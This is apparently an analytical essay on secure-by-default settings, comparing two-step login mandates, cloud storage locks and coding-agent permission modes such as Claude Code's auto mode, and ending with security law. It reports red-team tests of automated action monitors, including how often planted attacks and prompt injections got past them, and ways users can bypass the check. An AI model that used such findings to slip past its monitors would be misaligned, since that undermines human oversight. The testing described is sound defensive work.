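Facebook's mandate covered people at high risk of attack, such as journalists, activists and political candidates. Meta's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021) reports that over 90% of them used two-step login in early tests. These people were probably already more careful than the average user. Engadget reports that 1.5 million had joined the programme, and that 950,000 of them turned on two-step login because of it. If 90% of the 1.5 million now use it, about 400,000 (27%) must have used it already, nearly seven times the share on Facebook as a whole. An increase from 27% to 90% is still very large.

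A Google engineer said in 2018 that the company had decided against requiring two-step login because it feared losing users (The Washington Times, 2018). Going by GitHub's figures, at most about 5% of the contributors it required to use two-step login left rather than comply. Requests for help with two-step login fell by a third, which GitHub credits to redesigning the process beforehand.

Mandatory security settings may drive more users away from AI companies than from GitHub. A programmer whose project and colleagues are on GitHub can't easily leave, but someone who dislikes a coding agent's restrictions can install a competitor's agent in minutes.

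### Cloud storage that starts out locked

Amazon's S3 service keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but customers have often made them public by mistake. AWS announced in *Advanced Notice* (2022) that every new bucket would start with a setting that blocks public access. Buckets created through the service's website had had this setting by default since 2018, so the change mainly affected buckets created with commands and scripts. It took effect in all regions during April 2023, according to AWS (2023). Existing buckets kept their settings.

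Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. The share of their buckets with a lock rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share actually open to the public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. So the additional locks mostly went to buckets that would have been private anyway. The default could not close buckets that were already open, some of which are public on purpose, for instance to host a website's images.

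The default prevents future accidents, so its effect on the number of open buckets will appear only slowly, as customers replace old ones. Microsoft made a similar change for new storage accounts in November 2023, and Datadog found that the share of open containers there fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Part of that fall might come from differences in Datadog's customers from one year to the next. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the use of locks was levelling off by 2025.

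Another Amazon setting affects how rented servers fetch their login credentials from an internal service. Attackers can steal the credentials by exploiting the older version of that service, but customers can require the newer version. In September 2024, only 32% of the servers in Datadog's data required it, although 70% had used only the newer version for two weeks. At least 38% of servers were therefore open to the older attack even though requiring the newer version would apparently have broken nothing. Their owners gained no capability by leaving the requirement off, so it would be wrong to infer from their settings that they were trading security for capability.

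### Claude Code's new default

Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default on 14 August 2026 is unusual because the old default, a prompt before every file change and command, was stricter on paper. Auto mode had started as an opt-in preview earlier that year. When its automated check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

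In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends the broadest permissions users have saved, such as permission to run any Python program, so that those commands still go through the check. The permissions apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic treated users differently depending on what they had already chosen:

| User | What happened on 14 August |
|---|---|
| Individual or Team user with no default of their own | New sessions start in auto mode, with a notice |
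| Individual or Team user who had set another default | Keeps it, but may see a single prompt offering to switch |
| Member of a Team whose administrator had fixed a default | No change |
| Enterprise customer, or user who reaches Claude through the developer interface or another company's cloud | Auto mode stays opt-in for the time being |

Anthropic said it planned to extend the default to the last group within about a month. In an update on 22 October, it said enterprise administrators would get an email before the change, so at least some were still waiting. It also announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans the following week.

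Large customers often get more time to adopt mandatory security settings. Google planned to require two-step login for all users of its cloud service by the end of 2025. For company accounts that log in with a Google password, one version of Google Cloud's schedule gives a start date of 15 September 2026, and another gives 20 October. Accounts that log in through an employer's own system have no date yet. A sudden change can cause problems for thousands of employees at once, which is a fair reason to wait, but these customers also have a lot to lose from a security breach.

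All of Anthropic's evidence for the new default predates the change, and there appear to be no public figures on what users have done since. The change probably did least for the people at greatest risk, who had already chosen to use bypass mode. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting in that mode before the change.

Suppose that 100 sessions each include one dangerous command, and that manual approval stops 13.6% of these commands and auto mode stops 89%, as in Anthropic's experiment. With 75 sessions on manual approval and 25 in bypass mode, about 90 of the commands would run. If all 75 moved to auto mode, about 33 would run, 25 of them in bypass sessions. This calculation exaggerates the improvement, because some of the 75 were already in auto mode. It may also exaggerate the remaining danger, since people often use bypass mode in isolated environments.

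The default could still reduce the use of bypass mode over time, if people use that mode because they are tired of prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode for this reason, according to Anthropic, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. That figure doesn't show how many of those actions were dangerous. A better test would compare people who joined before and after August by how many turn on bypass mode within, say, three months of joining.

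A shared default also gives everyone who keeps it the same weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which the automated check would miss. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds one that works can try it on every user who has kept the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

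### Defaults in other companies' AI tools

OpenAI's Codex has an automated check called Auto-review. In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, this check cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% in Full Access mode to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may be different.

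No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but auto mode accounts for little of that result, because almost none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode either.

Neither company appears to have published how many people use each mode since August. The use of isolation is no better documented. Two of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared had a sandbox on by default. How often users of those two turn it off would be a useful comparison, but no one reports it.

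Uptake figures do exist for one AI security setting. Companies that rent AI models from a cloud provider can connect to them with a long-lived key, which works like a password that never expires, or with temporary credentials, which are safer. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found large differences between providers in September 2026:

| Provider | Are long-lived keys there from the start? | Organisations |
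|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | 97% leave them in place |
| Google (Gemini) | No, the customer creates them | Nearly half use them |
| Amazon Bedrock | No, the customer creates them | 17% use them |

The 97% counts organisations with working keys, whether or not anyone uses them, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. But a thief can still use a key that its owner has forgotten. It is very unlikely that 97% of Azure's customers considered the matter and wanted permanent keys.

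Defaults can also serve the supplier at the user's expense, because a company that benefits from data or from uninterrupted use will not always choose the default its users would want. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared the policies of five coding assistants in mid-2025 and found that four used consumers' code for training unless the user opted out. Policies have changed since then, and the example concerns privacy rather than security.

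### Five responses and the explanations they address

People who use a risky tool or setting do so for different reasons, so no single response will work on all of them.

| Response | Who it should help | When it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | People who don't know the risk or can't tell which product is safer | They know the risk and expect to gain more than they lose |
| An approved tool that is as capable | People with no safe option, or only a weak one | They prefer a familiar tool, or want to avoid their employer's logs |
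| Safer defaults | People who put off protecting themselves or never look at the settings | The protection keeps interrupting their work |
| Mandatory limits | People who accept risks that mostly fall on others | They can switch products or hide what they do |
| Liability for suppliers | Buyers who can't judge security, and outsiders who bear the loss | Nobody can establish what caused the damage |

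In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested whether better information would lead more Facebook users to turn on two-step login. They showed one of nine prompts to each of 697,212 US users who did not have it. About 1% of those who saw the plainest prompt clicked. A headline telling users that they could increase their own protection against hacking raised the click rate by a third, and explaining when Facebook would ask for a code raised it by 28%. The headline "Your security is our responsibility" made no detectable difference.

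The two successful changes together would bring the share to about 1.7%. In later experiments, clicks rose by another 26.5% when the prompt used the person's name, by over 20% when it covered the screen and by over 10% when it had a "Not Now" button. If all these gains multiplied, about 3% would click. These people had not yet enrolled, so they were probably harder to persuade than average, and a few might respond to each new prompt. The prompts also didn't give the odds of being hacked, so the experiments tested persuasion more than knowledge. But better wording could not close the gap between 3% and the 90% that Facebook reached with a mandate.

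There is less evidence that giving employees an equally capable approved tool reduces unapproved use than one might expect from how often people recommend it. Some of the employees who told Microsoft they had no approved option would presumably switch if they got one, but the Australian leaders saw unapproved use persist after approved tools became available. Neither study counted users before and after the approved tools arrived.

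Auto mode offers much of the freedom of bypass mode with more protection. It was already available to some customers when Anthropic reported that a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode. This is partial evidence that an opt-in alternative won't attract everyone, even if it is capable. Employers can go further by making the alternative the default, as Garner Health, a US company, did with auto mode for all 550 of its employees.

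**Mandatory limits.** A written ban is much weaker than a limit the system enforces. GitHub could stop people from contributing until they turned on two-step login, while an employer that bans chatbots has to rely partly on obedience. Bans seem to reduce the use of AI, since some employees in KPMG's data gave their employer's rules as a reason for never using it. They also seem to lead some people to hide their use, as with the blind and low-vision professionals who used AI secretly. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

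Users can bypass some limits that look mandatory. In auto mode, the automated check should never approve certain actions, such as sending passwords or private code outside the company, even if the user asks. But the user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

**Supplier liability** would raise the supplier's share of the loss. In Anderson's example, US banks bore the cost of disputed cash withdrawals and had less fraud as a result. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes some way towards this by treating software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and individuals will be able to claim compensation for destroyed data without proving that the supplier was careless. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not have covered the database that PocketOS lost and will do little for people who use coding agents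 at work.

Badly designed liability rules could also make protection worse. If a supplier escapes blame whenever the user has clicked "allow", it has a reason to bring back permission prompts that hardly anyone reads.

### The case for leaving the choice to users

The strongest practical argument against strict defaults is that people switch them off. Claude Code's old default was about as strict as a coding agent's can be, and users responded by approving nearly everything, saving broad permissions or turning on bypass mode. Amazon's storage lock was much easier to keep on because most buckets never need to be public, so their owners never notice it. A default that constantly interrupts people will not last as long as one that rarely does.

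The same protection is also worth more to some people than to others. Banning bypass mode everywhere would take away most of the benefit from people like Willison, who have already reduced the risk by isolating the agent.

Two-step login also takes time and can lock users out. Golla and colleagues cite an analysis of logs from two US universities in which the average user spent tens of minutes a year on it and about one attempt in twenty failed. They also cite a survey at Brigham Young University, taken a year after the university made two-step login mandatory, in which half of the 4,275 respondents said they had been locked out at least once. If a user spends 30 minutes a year on two-step login and a hacked account takes 10 hours to sort out, two-step login must reduce the yearly chance of being hacked by at least five percentage points to save time, which is a lot to expect for an account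 that holds nothing valuable.

The calculation is different for a GitHub contributor, because someone who takes over the account can insert malicious code into programs that many other people use. GitHub gave this as a reason for its mandate. Both GitHub and Facebook started with the users whose accounts mattered most. This fits Redmiles and colleagues' calculation that targeting people at high risk can be worthwhile when a universal mandate is not. GitHub also left people some choice of method, and it still accepts less secure text-message codes because some users have nothing better available.

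The argument for letting users choose is weaker when they are deciding about other people's data or can't see what they are choosing. Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help, since the participants in Yan's experiment who did so blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. Suppliers could restrict the dangerous setting without banning it. For example, an agent could offer bypass mode only after confirming that it is running in an isolated environment with no access to passwords. Experts like Willison would lose little, and a tired developer on an ordinary laptop would have to use auto mode or set up a container first.

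### Secure-by-default guidance and law

Governments have started to expect suppliers to make secure settings the default. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in six other countries published non-binding guidance, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which they expanded that October. The guidance advises software makers to ship products with the most important protections already on and at no extra charge. Many products come with a "hardening guide" that explains how to make them secure. The agencies want suppliers to provide a "loosening guide" instead, which explains the risk of turning each protection off.

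The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it came into force on 10 December 2024, with its obligations starting in stages:

| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Meet the remaining requirements, including a secure default configuration |

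From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to come with secure default settings and a way to return to them. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a product made specially for that customer. Security updates must install automatically by default where appropriate, but users must have an easy way to opt out. The Act thus regulates the default settings and leaves users free to change them. Manufacturers that break its main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

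The Act would probably cover a coding agent that people install on their computers, along with the remote service it depends on, but chatbots used only through a website would mostly fall outside it. It also exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which could exclude a project like OpenClaw, whose new sandbox was off by default.

The Act doesn't specify what a secure default is for an AI agent. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A regulator that required human approval for every action because it looks safer than letting the agent decide might therefore be requiring the weaker protection. It would do better to set a minimum share of planted dangerous commands that the default must stop in a test, and to have someone other than the supplier run that test.
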